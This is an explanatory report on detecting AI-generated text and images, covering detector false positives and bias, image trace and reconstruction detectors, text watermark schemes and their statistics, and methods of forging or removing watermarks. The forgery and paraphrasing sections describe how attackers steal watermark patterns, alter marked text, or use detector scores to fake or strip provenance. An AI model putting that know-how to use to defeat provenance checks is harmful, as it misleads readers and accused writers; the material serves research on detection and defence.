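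Some universities have decided that even a low error rate produces too many accusations. When Turnitin launched its detector, it reported a false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt University calculated that, at this rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers the university had checked the previous year, and switched it off. *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, by Do, who runs an education technology company, describes this case for a British audience. It advises universities to treat a score only as a reason to look more closely, and to publish the false positive rate they assume. But the pressure to use detectors is growing. The paper cites a 2026 survey in which 12% of British undergraduates said they put AI-generated text directly into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024.

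A writer can also be penalized without a formal accusation. The admissions office in the study of master's applications did not use detection software before the researchers' findings led it to overhaul its process. But its staff gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for essay quality and GPTZero's results. The staff were much less accurate than the software at identifying AI-written essays, with an AUROC of 0.70. An applicant who wrote their own essay could therefore receive a lower rating because it sounded like AI, and never find out why.

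Nakajima and Mizuno report that the journal *PNAS Nexus* lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes the case of Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told her that several detectors had flagged her writing sample, which she says she wrote herself. She believes she lost the job because of this, although the client says the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids em dashes and certain words, and sometimes leaves out commas, to make her writing look more human.

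In May 2026 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, said that detectors create an atmosphere "reminiscent of witch hunts". Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't use them to screen manuscripts, even though a flood of machine-written submissions forced the magazine to stop accepting manuscripts for a while in 2023. He thinks some detectors could help editors who check the results themselves, but he believes a suspicious submission should end in "rejection, not an accusation". Rejection without an accusation spares the author a public charge, but an innocent author then has nothing to appeal against.

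### Whether images have a counterpart

Uneven errors also occur outside text. Stowe and colleagues note that bias has been studied extensively in detectors of deepfakes, which are fake video or audio, often of real people. They also cite evidence that people are biased when judging whether a social media profile is fake. A classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces can make more mistakes on dark-skinned ones, much as a text classifier trained on few essays by English learners can misjudge their writing.

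Text and image detectors put different people at risk of false accusation, though. A text detector reacts to an author's writing habits, which carry over from one piece to the next, so it can flag the same student repeatedly. A detector for AI-generated faces reacts to the person in the picture, who may not have taken or posted it. Photographers can often answer an accusation with the original camera file or other shots of the same scene. Writers need to have kept drafts, and a detector given only the finished text cannot take those into account.

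## How detectors recognise generated images by their traces

Cameras and image generators produce pixels in very different ways, and both leave marks in the image. Trace-based detectors look for these marks. The best detectors now recognise unaltered output from most generators, including some that appeared years after those they were trained on, but they miss many of the fakes that circulate online.

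### Where the traces come from

The pixels on a camera's sensor differ slightly in sensitivity, which adds the same faint pattern to every photograph the camera takes. Most sensors also measure only one colour at each pixel. The camera's software estimates the other two from nearby pixels, which creates regular relationships between neighbouring values. A generator has no sensor, so its pictures usually lack these patterns. Their absence is only weak evidence that a picture was generated, because heavy resizing and compression can also remove them from a genuine photograph.

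Generators leave their own patterns in images. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, makes a 512-by-512-pixel picture from a 64-by-64 grid. Its decoder doubles the grid's width and height three times, each time adding new values between the old ones and blending them in with a filter learned in training. Imperfect blending leaves a faint pattern that repeats every two pixels, and later doublings stretch it so that it repeats every four or eight.

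These patterns are easiest to see in the picture's frequencies, which describe how quickly it changes from place to place. A gradually darkening sky is a low frequency, and a change from one pixel to the next is a high one. Suppose a row of pixels has the spectrum X(f), which gives the strength of each frequency f in cycles per pixel. Inserting a zero after every pixel doubles the row's length and produces the spectrum

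Y(f) = X(2f).

X repeats at intervals of one cycle per pixel, so Y repeats at intervals of half a cycle per pixel. Y contains the original spectrum around f = 0 and an unwanted copy around f = ½, the highest frequency that pixels can represent. The filter should remove the copy, and any part of it that remains appears as a peak in the spectrum. *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023) found visible artifacts of this kind in images from diffusion models, older generative adversarial networks (GANs) and VQ-GAN models, which build a picture from tokens.

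Much of this evidence is in the high frequencies, which JPEG compression and shrinking discard first. *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models* (2022) reports that detectors do much worse after the resizing and compression that social networks routinely apply.

### Reconstructing the picture

A generator can usually reproduce its own pictures more accurately than it can reproduce photographs. Detectors can use this difference much as text detectors use perplexity. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, describe the reconstruction of a picture x as Π(x) + δ(x), where Π(x) is the closest picture the generator can make and δ(x) is a random error. The reconstruction errors are then

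generated picture: |δ(x)|

photograph: |x − Π(x) − δ(x)|.

The generator can reproduce an image it made, so only the random error remains. It generally can't reproduce a photograph, so the distance between the photograph and Π(x) adds to the error.

DIRE, an early detector of this kind, reconstructs each picture with a full diffusion process, which is slow. *AEROBLADE* (2024) uses only the autoencoder, the pair of networks that compresses a picture to the small grid and expands it again. It passes the picture through three autoencoders and keeps the smallest reconstruction error, which was consistently lower for generated images than for real ones. The method needs no training, and it also worked on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, without access to Midjourney's own autoencoder.

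The signal weakens as generators improve, because Π(x) gets closer to the photograph and the random error hides the remaining distance. Qi and colleagues therefore reconstruct the picture twice, giving x′ and then x″, and calculate |x − x′| − |x′ − x″|. If the random error is about the same both times, it cancels out, and the result is close to zero for a generated picture and close to |x − Π(x)| for a photograph. They report improvements of around 20% to 30% over the strongest earlier detector. The method does not restore the signal, so it would still fail if a generator could reproduce every photograph exactly.

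### From one generator to general features

Another approach is to train a classifier on real and generated pictures and let it learn the traces itself. *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019) showed that such a classifier could recognise images from generators that were not used in its training. Its generated training images came from one GAN, ProGAN, and its test images from 11 models. However, *GenDet* (2023) reports that the classifier's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks fakes above real images, was 100% on ProGAN but 59% on SAN, another of the models.

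Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) explain in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* that a classifier trained on GAN images learns the patterns that GANs leave and treats everything else as real, including pictures from newer kinds of generator. They therefore used a large model, such as OpenAI's CLIP, that had been trained to match pictures with captions but never to separate real from fake. The model turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, and their detector gives a new picture the label of the known example with the most similar features. On diffusion and token-based generators not seen in training, the detector was 25.9 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier method.

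Specialised detectors can still fail almost completely on a new generator. In *Fleet* (2026), a detector called SAFE caught every ProGAN image but only 0.1% of those by Nano Banana Pro, a recent Google generator. Another detector, AIDE, caught 99.5% of the ProGAN images and 4.5% of the Nano Banana Pro images. Both rarely flagged real images. A detector based on CLIP features caught 56.6% of the Nano Banana Pro images but flagged about 24% of real ones.

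Laboratory results can also be misleading because of how researchers collect images. In GenImage, a standard collection of more than a million images, the real and generated pictures are compressed differently, so a detector can do well by recognising the compression. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compresses all the generated images to reduce this problem. Badly matched training examples mislead text classifiers in the same way.

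Researchers usually replace the older classifiers with a small classifier on top of a very large vision model. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) trained such classifiers on 162,000 images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and as many real photographs, then tested them on ten generators, nine of which were not in the training data.

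| Vision model | Average AUROC | Lowest AUROC on any generator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 0.849 | 0.727 |
| MetaCLIP 2 | 0.969 | 0.929 |
| DINOv3, largest version | 0.988 | 0.922 |
| DINOv3, largest version, partly retrained | 0.995 | 0.974 |

The DINOv3 classifiers were almost perfect on PixelDiT, a November 2025 generator with no autoencoder, so they must recognise something other than the marks of one decoder. Resizing or fairly strong JPEG compression changed their accuracy little, but strong blurring and added noise made them miss more fakes.

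To find out what these classifiers recognise, Cozzolino and colleagues used a diffusion model to add a controlled amount of noise to 1,000 real photographs and then remove it. Even with little noise, the classifier's score rose above 0.5, which counts as AI-generated. The results at that level looked almost identical to the photographs, so mistakes such as malformed hands could not have caused the high scores.

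Cozzolino and colleagues then combined the low frequencies of one version with the high frequencies of the other. The detector's verdict depended mostly on the low frequencies, which explains why ordinary compression does little harm to detection. The regenerated pictures also varied less than the originals, much as chat models use a narrower range of wording than people do. The analysis covers only two versions of Stable Diffusion, and the researchers do not yet know how the diffusion process produces these differences.

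Researchers have not settled which vision model works best or how much to retrain it. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) reports that purely visual models such as DINOv3 now have an advantage over models trained with captions. But *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) suggests that researchers have underused models trained with captions. Starting the small classifier from the model's features for the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" raised one model's average score on nine sets of internet images from 84.8% to 92.9%.

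### Pictures collected from the internet

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, mostly through the checking site TrueMedia.org. They kept only images with photorealistic faces. Three open detectors had AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on their original test sets but 0.52 to 0.56 on these images, which is barely better than guessing.

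The best commercial detector did much better. It caught 71% of the fakes, and 99% of the images it flagged were fake. About 63% of all the images were fake, so its false positive rate was roughly 1%. People tended to submit pictures they could not judge, so the set is harder than everyday images. The commercial detectors date from December 2024, and the companies have probably improved them since.

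*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested newer detectors. Its dataset has 108,750 real images and 185,750 generated ones from 42 generators. The organisers left images from most of the strongest generators out of the training data they supplied. They also altered half of the test images, both real and generated, with one to five random operations such as blurring, compression and added noise.

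The winning system, which combines six DINOv3 models, had an AUROC of 0.997 on unaltered images and 0.972 on altered ones. The ninth-placed system scored 0.995 and 0.834, so the alterations separated the teams much more than the new generators did. The winners had collected images from commercial generators, including a version of Nano Banana, so some of the test generators were less new to their system than the organisers intended. The organisers ranked systems by AUROC alone, so it's unclear how many fakes the winner would catch at a false positive rate of 1%.

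Two members of the winning team have since helped to build a harder test, *WildAIGC-Bench*. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used news reports and fact-checks to find 600 generated or edited images that had circulated online, many as supposed evidence of real events, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. The detectors tested include vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures. Some had been trained specifically for detection, while others were only given the picture and asked for a verdict and a short reason.

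| Type of detector | Average TPR | Average FPR | Most accurate of its type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (10) | 28% | 12% | B-Free: TPR 36%, FPR 3% |
| Vision-language models trained for detection (6) | 39% | 18% | UniGenDet: TPR 45%, FPR 10% |
| General vision-language models (8) | 52% | 6% | Gemini 3.8 Flash: TPR 60%, FPR 1.6% |

The visual detector PE-518 averaged 95% balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on real and on generated images, on eight older test sets, but only 61% here. It had scored 91% on ITW-SM, which *Automated In-the-Wild Data Collection for Continual AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes as 10,000 images from four social media platforms. The fakes in ITW-SM came from accounts that openly share AI images, and these may be easier to recognise than pictures intended to pass as news. Moving the threshold would not solve the problem, because the visual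 detectors' AUROCs also fell, by 7 to 45 points. The competition's winning system was not among the detectors tested.

General chatbots did best partly because they used information outside the pixels. Shown a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, Kimi K3 reasoned that the sign had survived the wildfire. Twelve of the images came from posts that contained both evidence of AI generation, such as a generator's visible logo, and text describing the supposed event. With these cropped out, the chatbots' average true positive rate on those images fell by 45 points. On 35 other images, where cropping removed neither clue, it rose by one point. Some of the fakes, or articles debunking them, may also have been in the chatbots' training data.

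Small edits were the hardest to detect. The study included the original photographs for 20 edited images, and for 17 of them most detectors classified both versions as real. In one case, someone had removed two parked vehicles from a photograph to make it look as if a fire hazard had been cleared, and none of the 24 detectors judged both versions correctly. Most of the pixels in such an image came from a camera, so neither "real" nor "AI-generated" fits the whole picture well. The same is true of an essay that a chatbot has partly rewritten.

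### Documents and screenshots

Detectors do especially badly on pictures that consist mostly of writing. For *TextFake*, Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 real screenshots and photographs of paper documents in 28 languages and generated 10,000 fake ones to match. Representative detectors averaged 86.7% accuracy on GenImage but 51.8% on this set. None of the 17 methods tested, which included chatbots from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, reached 80%.

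The detector FreqNet caught 27% of the text-filled images made by OpenAI's GPT Image 2, but 90% of its ordinary scenes without text. The chatbot GPT-5.4 caught 38% and 93%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues argue that the sharp edges of letters fill the high frequencies with legitimate detail, which hides the generator's traces.

They support this by showing that most detectors were less accurate on images with more text, but this may simply be because the images with little text were mostly real. ResNet50, one of the detectors, correctly identified 98.8% of all the real images but 25.4% of the fakes. If text density made no difference to its accuracy, it would be about 91% accurate on a group in which 90% of the images were real, and about 56% accurate on a group in which 41% were real. Its measured accuracy was 91.8% on images with little text and 55.8% on images with a medium amount.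 The same two proportions also reproduce the results for CNNDetection and Gram-Net almost exactly.

Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Beyond Natural Images*. They used the same generators and settings to make fake versions of 545 photographs of documents and 545 ordinary photographs. The average AUROC of six detectors was about 7 points lower on documents. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector DDA caught 73% of the fake ordinary photographs and 59% of the fake documents.

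Within the documents, however, areas with more text were easier to judge. DDA caught 45% of fakes from areas without text and 63% from the densest areas. Dense text lowered the detectors' scores, so at a fixed threshold of 0.5 they missed many fakes that they would have caught at a lower one. For B-Free, the threshold that kept the false positive rate at 5% fell from 0.78 in blank areas to 0.21 in the densest text. Text can therefore make a detector miss a fake at its default threshold, even though areas with text contain more evidence than blank ones.

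Fu and colleagues also built a larger test with 27,000 fake documents. The best existing detector, PROBE from *Where Detectors Fail*, averaged 70.2% accuracy. Their own detector, which was trained on documents and examined only the part of the page with the most text, reached 85.3%, but it averaged only 61% on photographed documents edited by Nano Banana 2. Most detectors did no better than chance on edited versions of files that had always been digital.

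Ordinary handling makes these failures worse. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best detector's accuracy fell from 79% to 57% after JPEG compression, and to 50% after they added the wavy interference that appears in a photograph of a screen. Another detector, DFFreq, classified every image as real after compression and nearly every image as fake after added noise. An insurer checking photographed receipts could therefore get different results depending on which app the customer used to send them.

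### How this compares with text

Most benchmarks test detectors on text or images, but not both. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* covers images, video and audio but not text, and the tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI include no images. Results from separate benchmarks can still be compared if the test conditions are similar.

| Condition | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered output, up-to-date detector | Pangram missed 0–2% of whole passages and wrongly flagged 0–0.8% | The NTIRE winner's AUROC was 0.997 |
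| Generator new to the detector | Detectors trained on OpenAI's earlier models caught 27% of GPT-5's rewritten abstracts at 1% FPR | SAFE caught 0.1% of Nano Banana Pro's images, but the best DINOv3 classifier's AUROC was at least 0.97 on nine new generators |
| Ordinary sharing | Copying and pasting leaves every word intact | The NTIRE winner's AUROC fell to 0.972 after alterations |

For long, unaltered passages, the best text detectors are at least as good as the best image detectors, and they seem to make fewer false accusations. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram caught nearly all fully AI-generated texts and flagged no human ones, while the best detector on *WildAIGC-Bench* caught 60% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1.6% of photographs. The comparison is unfair to image detectors, because the fake pictures had circulated online and included small edits, whereas the texts came from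 research collections. An equivalent text test would need AI-generated news stories, reviews and letters that people had published, with proof of how each was written.

Image detectors have a clearer advantage on generators they have never seen. A classifier trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022, recognised images from generators released three years later, while text classifiers needed retraining after a single change of model. Imitating a style should also do less to help generated images escape detection. Copying an author's style helped chatbots do so in Epoch AI's tests. Asking for a picture in a particular photographer's style changes what it shows, but the same network still computes the pixels.

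Sharing reduces that advantage, because posting an image usually weakens its traces, while pasted text keeps all of its traces until somebody rewrites it.

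## How a watermark is put into text

Trace-based detectors depend on unintended differences, which change with every new model. A provider can instead create a difference deliberately by controlling how its software draws each token. Text watermarks do this with numbers computed from a secret key, and the main schemes differ in how those numbers affect the draw.

### Green tokens and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a scheme that researchers still use as a standard comparison. For each new token, the software takes four steps:

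1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, which the software would normally convert straight into a probability.
2. The software combines the secret key with one or more of the preceding tokens to produce a seed for a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a "green" list, which holds a share γ of the tokens, and a "red" list, which holds the rest.
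4. The software adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token.

The split changes from step to step, so "grey" might be green after "and" but red after "was". Anyone with the key can recompute every split from the finished text.

Adding δ to a green token's score multiplies its probability relative to any red token by e^δ, which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. If a green token and a red token each have a probability of 50%, the green token's rises to 88%. A red token that starts at 99% stays at 93% or higher. The scheme therefore changes the model's choices much more when several tokens are likely than when one is nearly certain. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a simpler version that bans red tokens, but it could stop a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

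The detector needs the key but not the model. It recomputes the lists and counts the green tokens. In a text of T tokens by someone who does not know the key, about γT should be green. The z-score measures how far the actual count G is above that, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) ÷ √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

With half of the vocabulary green (γ = 0.5), three texts would score as follows.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Chance of this many green tokens without the key |
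|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 (70%) | 5.7 | Less than 1 in 100 million |
| 200 | 120 (60%) | 2.8 | About 1 in 350 |
| 800 | 480 (60%) | 5.7 | Less than 1 in 100 million |

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. That threshold would miss the middle text, but a detector set to a 1% false positive rate, with a threshold of about 2.3, would flag it. Quadrupling a text's length doubles z if the share of green tokens stays the same.

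They tested the scheme on OPT-1.3B, a small open model from Meta, by having it continue about 500 web texts for 200 tokens each. With δ at 2, about 160 of the 200 tokens were green on average. The detector caught 98.4% of these texts and flagged no human-written ones. With δ at 1, it caught 76.7%.

The calculated false positive rate assumes that each token is an independent chance event. If a person writes "Barack Obama" 30 times, "Obama" could be green all 30 times, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting a repeated phrase only once. The z-score also treats the number of green tokens as if it followed a bell curve. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this produces more false positives than expected in short texts. For example, if a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 16-token human text will exceed a z of 4 about 3 times in 10,000, roughly nine times the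 rate the bell curve predicts. Calculating the exact binomial probability corrects this error.

### Keeping the model's probabilities

Green lists make a model favour some words over others, which changes its writing slightly. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) notes that production systems use schemes that avoid this. Averaged over all possible keys, each token comes up exactly as often as it would without a watermark. Anthropic compares this to a board game in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves are just as varied, but someone who knows the digits can check afterwards whether they came from pi.

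Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2022, which researchers call the Gumbel method. The key and the preceding tokens give every token in the vocabulary a number r between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that the model gives a token, the software picks the token with the largest value of

r^(1/p).

Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. The values are then about 0.31 and 0.77, so the software writes "grey". If the preceding words were different, the numbers would be different too, and the software might write "overcast".

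Taking logarithms shows why the method preserves the model's probabilities. The token with the largest r^(1/p) is the one with the smallest −ln(r)/p. Since r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, −ln(r)/p has the same distribution as the waiting time for an event that occurs at rate p. The chance that a particular event comes first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. Here the rates are the tokens' probabilities, which add up to 1, so each token is chosen with probability p.

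The detector recomputes r for every token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − r). In unmarked text, the average is 1 per token. In marked text, the average is higher because the chosen tokens tend to have a high r. If every step is an even choice between two tokens, the average is 1.5, and 200 tokens score about 300 instead of 200. The standard deviation for 200 unmarked tokens is about 14, so the difference is about seven standard deviations. A token that was certain to be chosen still averages 1, so it adds no evidence.

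With the Gumbel method, the same key and prompt always produce the same text, so a user who asks for another answer gets the first one again. TextSeal, a scheme from Meta, restores some variety by choosing at random between two keys at every token.

Someone without the key could notice such repetition by asking the same question many times. Undetectable watermarks, introduced by Christ, Gunn and Zamir, have to meet a stricter standard. Nobody without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked output with a feasible amount of computing, however many texts they request. Their design uses a stretch of the model's own output to seed the choices that follow, but only once the stretch has enough entropy that it will almost certainly never occur again. A short or predictable answer may never reach that point, which is the problem that Mazor, Morgan and Pass take up in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy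 LLM Outputs?*

### Tournament sampling in Gemini

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for its Gemini chatbot, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, and Anthropic uses a version of it for Claude.

In a small example, the software draws eight candidates from the model's next-token distribution. A likely token can appear several times among them. The software uses the key and the previous four tokens to assign every token a 0 or a 1 for each of three rounds. In the first round, it pairs up the candidates and keeps the one with the higher number from each pair, settling ties at random. It repeats this with the four winners and then with the last two, using new numbers each time. The final winner becomes the next token.

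Both candidates in a pair come from the same distribution, and over all keys each is equally likely to have the higher number, so the winner is distributed like an ordinary draw from the model. The software can also compare three or more candidates at a time, which makes the watermark stronger but distorts the model's probabilities.

To check a text, the detector averages the 0s and 1s assigned to its tokens. Unmarked text averages 0.5. Suppose the model is equally likely to choose either of two tokens. In a first-round match, the two candidates are the same token half the time, and the winner averages 0.5. The other half of the time they differ, and the winner averages 0.75, so the overall average is 0.625. If one token has a probability of 99%, the candidates differ in only 2% of matches, and the average is 0.505. Each round leaves less choice between tokens, so later rounds add less evidence.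 Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Running every match would take about a billion candidates per token, but the software can calculate the result directly from the probabilities.

Google tested whether the watermark affected quality by sending a random share of Gemini users' queries to a marked model and an equal share to an unmarked one. Across nearly 20 million responses, the marked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. Thumbs ratings are a crude measure of quality, but in a separate test of Gemma 7B, a smaller open model from Google, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and also found no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

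The experiment measured quality and did not test how well the detector worked. The watermark made Gemma 7B 0.57% slower and made repeated answers to the same question less varied.

### How often the detector finds it

On unedited answers from open models, SynthID-Text detected more watermarked texts than the Gumbel method at the same length and a 1% false positive rate. The difference was largest at low temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, so a low temperature gives a watermark fewer chances to affect which token is chosen.

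OpenAI has published detection figures for textGrain, the text watermark it began to introduce in October 2026. At a 1% false positive rate, its detector caught about 80% of 200-token passages about psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones, as Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Detection rates were substantially lower for mathematics. OpenAI says textGrain performed at least as well as the other schemes it tested, including SynthID-Text, so these figures are probably a fair guide to what a commercial text watermark can do.

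They are clearly worse than the nearly perfect detection Gilani and colleagues found in three open models from 150 tokens onward. Differences between the models may explain much of the gap. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token. The 98.4% for green lists was also measured under favorable conditions, since OPT-1.3B is a small base model without the assistant training that narrows a model's choices. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations.

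### Code, quotations and short answers

Kirchenbauer and colleagues' detector missed some texts whose wording was predictable. In one, the model had reproduced part of a news story almost word for word, and z was −1.1. In another, it had filled in a standard format for ice hockey results, with times in several time zones, and z was 2.4. The detector caught all 375 texts with the highest entropy.

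Predictable tokens also weaken the evidence from the others. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of code, and only 40 of them, such as variable names and words in comments, involve a real choice. If 80% of those 40 are green, along with half of the other 160, the total is 112 and z is only 1.7. Counting the 40 alone would give a z of 3.8. Some detectors therefore use a second language model to estimate how much choice each token involved, and give more weight to tokens that involved more choice. This makes the watermark easier to detect in text like the code above, but it cannot help with a quotation or a one-word answer, where the model had no choice.

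User settings can also remove the choice between words that a watermark relies on. Anthropic lists six older Claude models whose output may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings.

Providers could try to force a signal into short texts by pushing the model harder towards favoured tokens. *Look It Up* (Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk, 2026) extends the green-list method to carry a 24-bit identifier, enough to distinguish about 16.8 million sources. The method expands the identifier into 127 bits and puts one bit into each token by favouring one half of the vocabulary or the other. The extra bits let the detector recover the identifier even when up to 17 of the 127 are wrong. The paper sets δ to 6, which multiplies a favoured token's odds by about 400. Recovery was still worse for very short texts from some models with assistant training, because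 the models were often too certain of the next token for the push to change it. *EntroBench* (2026) found that more detectable watermarks generally lowered output quality, by an amount that depended on the task.

### When a model edits human writing

When a chatbot corrects a text, it normally writes out the whole text again, including the parts it doesn't change. It has almost no choice of tokens when it copies a sentence, so the copied parts carry almost no watermark signal. Its own changes do carry the signal, and a long document may contain enough of them to trigger the detector even if a person wrote most of the words.

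Suppose a company asks a chatbot with a green-list watermark to tidy a press release of 1,300 tokens. The chatbot chooses 200 of the tokens itself, and 80% of those are green. About half of the 1,100 copied tokens are green by chance, so the total is about 710 and z is 3.3. A detector set to a 1% false positive rate would flag the press release, although people wrote about 85% of it. A press release twice as long, with the same proportion of changes, would have a z of 4.7, which also exceeds Kirchenbauer and colleagues' stricter threshold. If the chatbot had changed only 2% of the original 1,300 tokens, z would be about 0.4.

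Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that communications teams could put an AI signature on human-drafted press releases by having Claude clean up, format or translate them. Anthropic replies that if a user asks Claude to correct only grammar and punctuation, there might be too few changes for the watermark to register. Both claims are plausible, because whether it registers depends on how many words the model picks and how long the document is. The model has much more freedom when asked to tidy up a draft than when asked to fix its commas.

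When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries a full watermark even if a person wrote the original. A detector cannot distinguish the translation from an article that Claude wrote from scratch.

### Forging a watermark

The z-score's false positive rate applies only to writers who know nothing about the key or its pattern, not to people trying to make a text test positive.

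One way to forge a watermarked text is to edit one that already carries the watermark. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) describes "piggyback" attacks, in which someone reverses the meaning of a marked text by changing a few words, or inserts hate speech into it, and the watermark survives. If 280 of a text's 400 tokens are green, z is 8. Inserting the word "not" changes the colour of at most one or two tokens, so z stays close to 8 even though the text now makes the opposite claim.

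Other forgers work out part of the pattern and apply it to their own text. A green-list watermark makes certain tokens unusually common after certain others, and these preferences show up in a large enough sample of the model's output. Sadasivan and colleagues used this in 2023 to forge the original green-list watermark. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (2024) automated the process at a one-time cost of under $50 per scheme. More than 80% of the forgeries succeeded against a variant intended to hide the pattern by having each token help determine its own colour. Knowing part of the pattern also made watermarks easier to remove.

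Kirchenbauer and colleagues estimated that working out every list would take about as many tokens as the vocabulary size raised to the power 1 + h, where h is the number of preceding tokens used for the seed. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 billion tokens for one preceding token and about 6 billion billion for three. But a forger needs only the lists for common phrases, so these figures greatly overstate the protection.

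Watermarks that don't change the output distribution should be harder to forge in this way, because they leave less of a pattern for an outsider to find. *StealthInk* (2025) makes this argument for its own scheme. These watermarks are still vulnerable if the forger can use a detector that reveals enough. Milis and colleagues tested this on 1,000 human-written answers averaging 220 tokens, with the detector's false positive rate set at 0.1%. They either had a small language model rewrite each answer or replaced 10% of its words. The table shows how often the altered answers tested positive.

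| Watermark and method | No detector | Detector gives yes or no | Detector gives a score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel, rewriting | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Gumbel, word changes | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |
| Green list, rewriting | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green list, word changes | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

A detector that only answers yes or no gave these forgers almost no help, while one that showed token scores often let them succeed. A detector that reports an exact probability for the whole text helps nearly as much, because the forger can estimate the token scores from it. The no-detector column covers only blind attempts, so it doesn't measure the danger from someone who has studied the model's output.

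How much the risk of forgery weakens a watermark as evidence depends on who would benefit from forging one. A student has no reason to add a watermark to their own essay, so a strong positive result still suggests that a model wrote or reworked it. A defamatory post with Claude's watermark is much weaker evidence that Claude wrote the defamatory part, because whoever posted it may have changed a few words in a genuine Claude text. The false positive rate, however small, doesn't measure that possibility.

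### Defences against forgery

The simplest defence is to restrict the detector. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend that providers with a public detector watch for people submitting many slight variations of the same text. OpenAI goes further and gives access only to approved researchers and expert organizations, and its detector reports only whether it finds a watermark. But this means a newspaper or an accused student can't check a text independently.

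Providers can also make the pattern harder to learn. Using more preceding tokens for the seed multiplies the number of lists, but it makes the watermark more fragile. If the seed depends on five tokens, changing one of them scrambles the lists for the next five. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore suggest using two or three for the basic scheme. They also suggest picking one of several keys at random for each text, with every token green under half of the keys, so that no token is favoured on average. The detector must then try every key, and each test needs a stricter threshold to keep the overall FPR the same.

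Milis and colleagues propose making half of the watermark public. The software picks one of two keys at random for each token, and the provider releases a detector for only one of them. In genuine marked text, the two keys give about equally strong signals. A forger who works with the public detector strengthens only the public signal, creating an imbalance. To judge whether the imbalance could be chance, the provider swaps the two scores at randomly chosen tokens, repeats this many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large. The strongest forgery made almost all of the human texts test positive for the watermark, but the imbalance test identified most of them as forgeries.

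The balance test does not help when someone changes a few words of a genuine text without consulting the detector, because that damages both signals about equally. Some researchers try to stop these attacks by deriving the watermark from the text's meaning. *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* describes one such method, which trains a model so that the watermark should break when an edit changes the meaning, such as inserting "not", but survive harmless rewording, such as replacing "big" with "large".

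A cryptographic signature hidden in the wording would be stronger still, because anyone could verify it but only the provider could create it. Milis and colleagues consider the existing designs impractical because some work only if an unbroken stretch of the text survives, and others are infeasible to build for low-entropy text.

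## What paraphrasing does to the evidence in a text

Paraphrasing a text replaces the tokens that hold evidence of its origin, while copying preserves them. The watermark signal weakens towards the level expected by chance, and the rewriter's writing patterns replace those of the first model. Only a provider's stored copy stays the same, because it is on the provider's computers.

### How rewriting removes the evidence

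Suppose a 300-token text carries a green-list watermark. Half of the vocabulary is green at each step, and 70% of the text's tokens are green, which gives a z-score of 6.9. A second model without a watermark then rewrites the text at the same length, keeping 60% of the tokens, scattered at random. Only about half of the tokens it adds are green.

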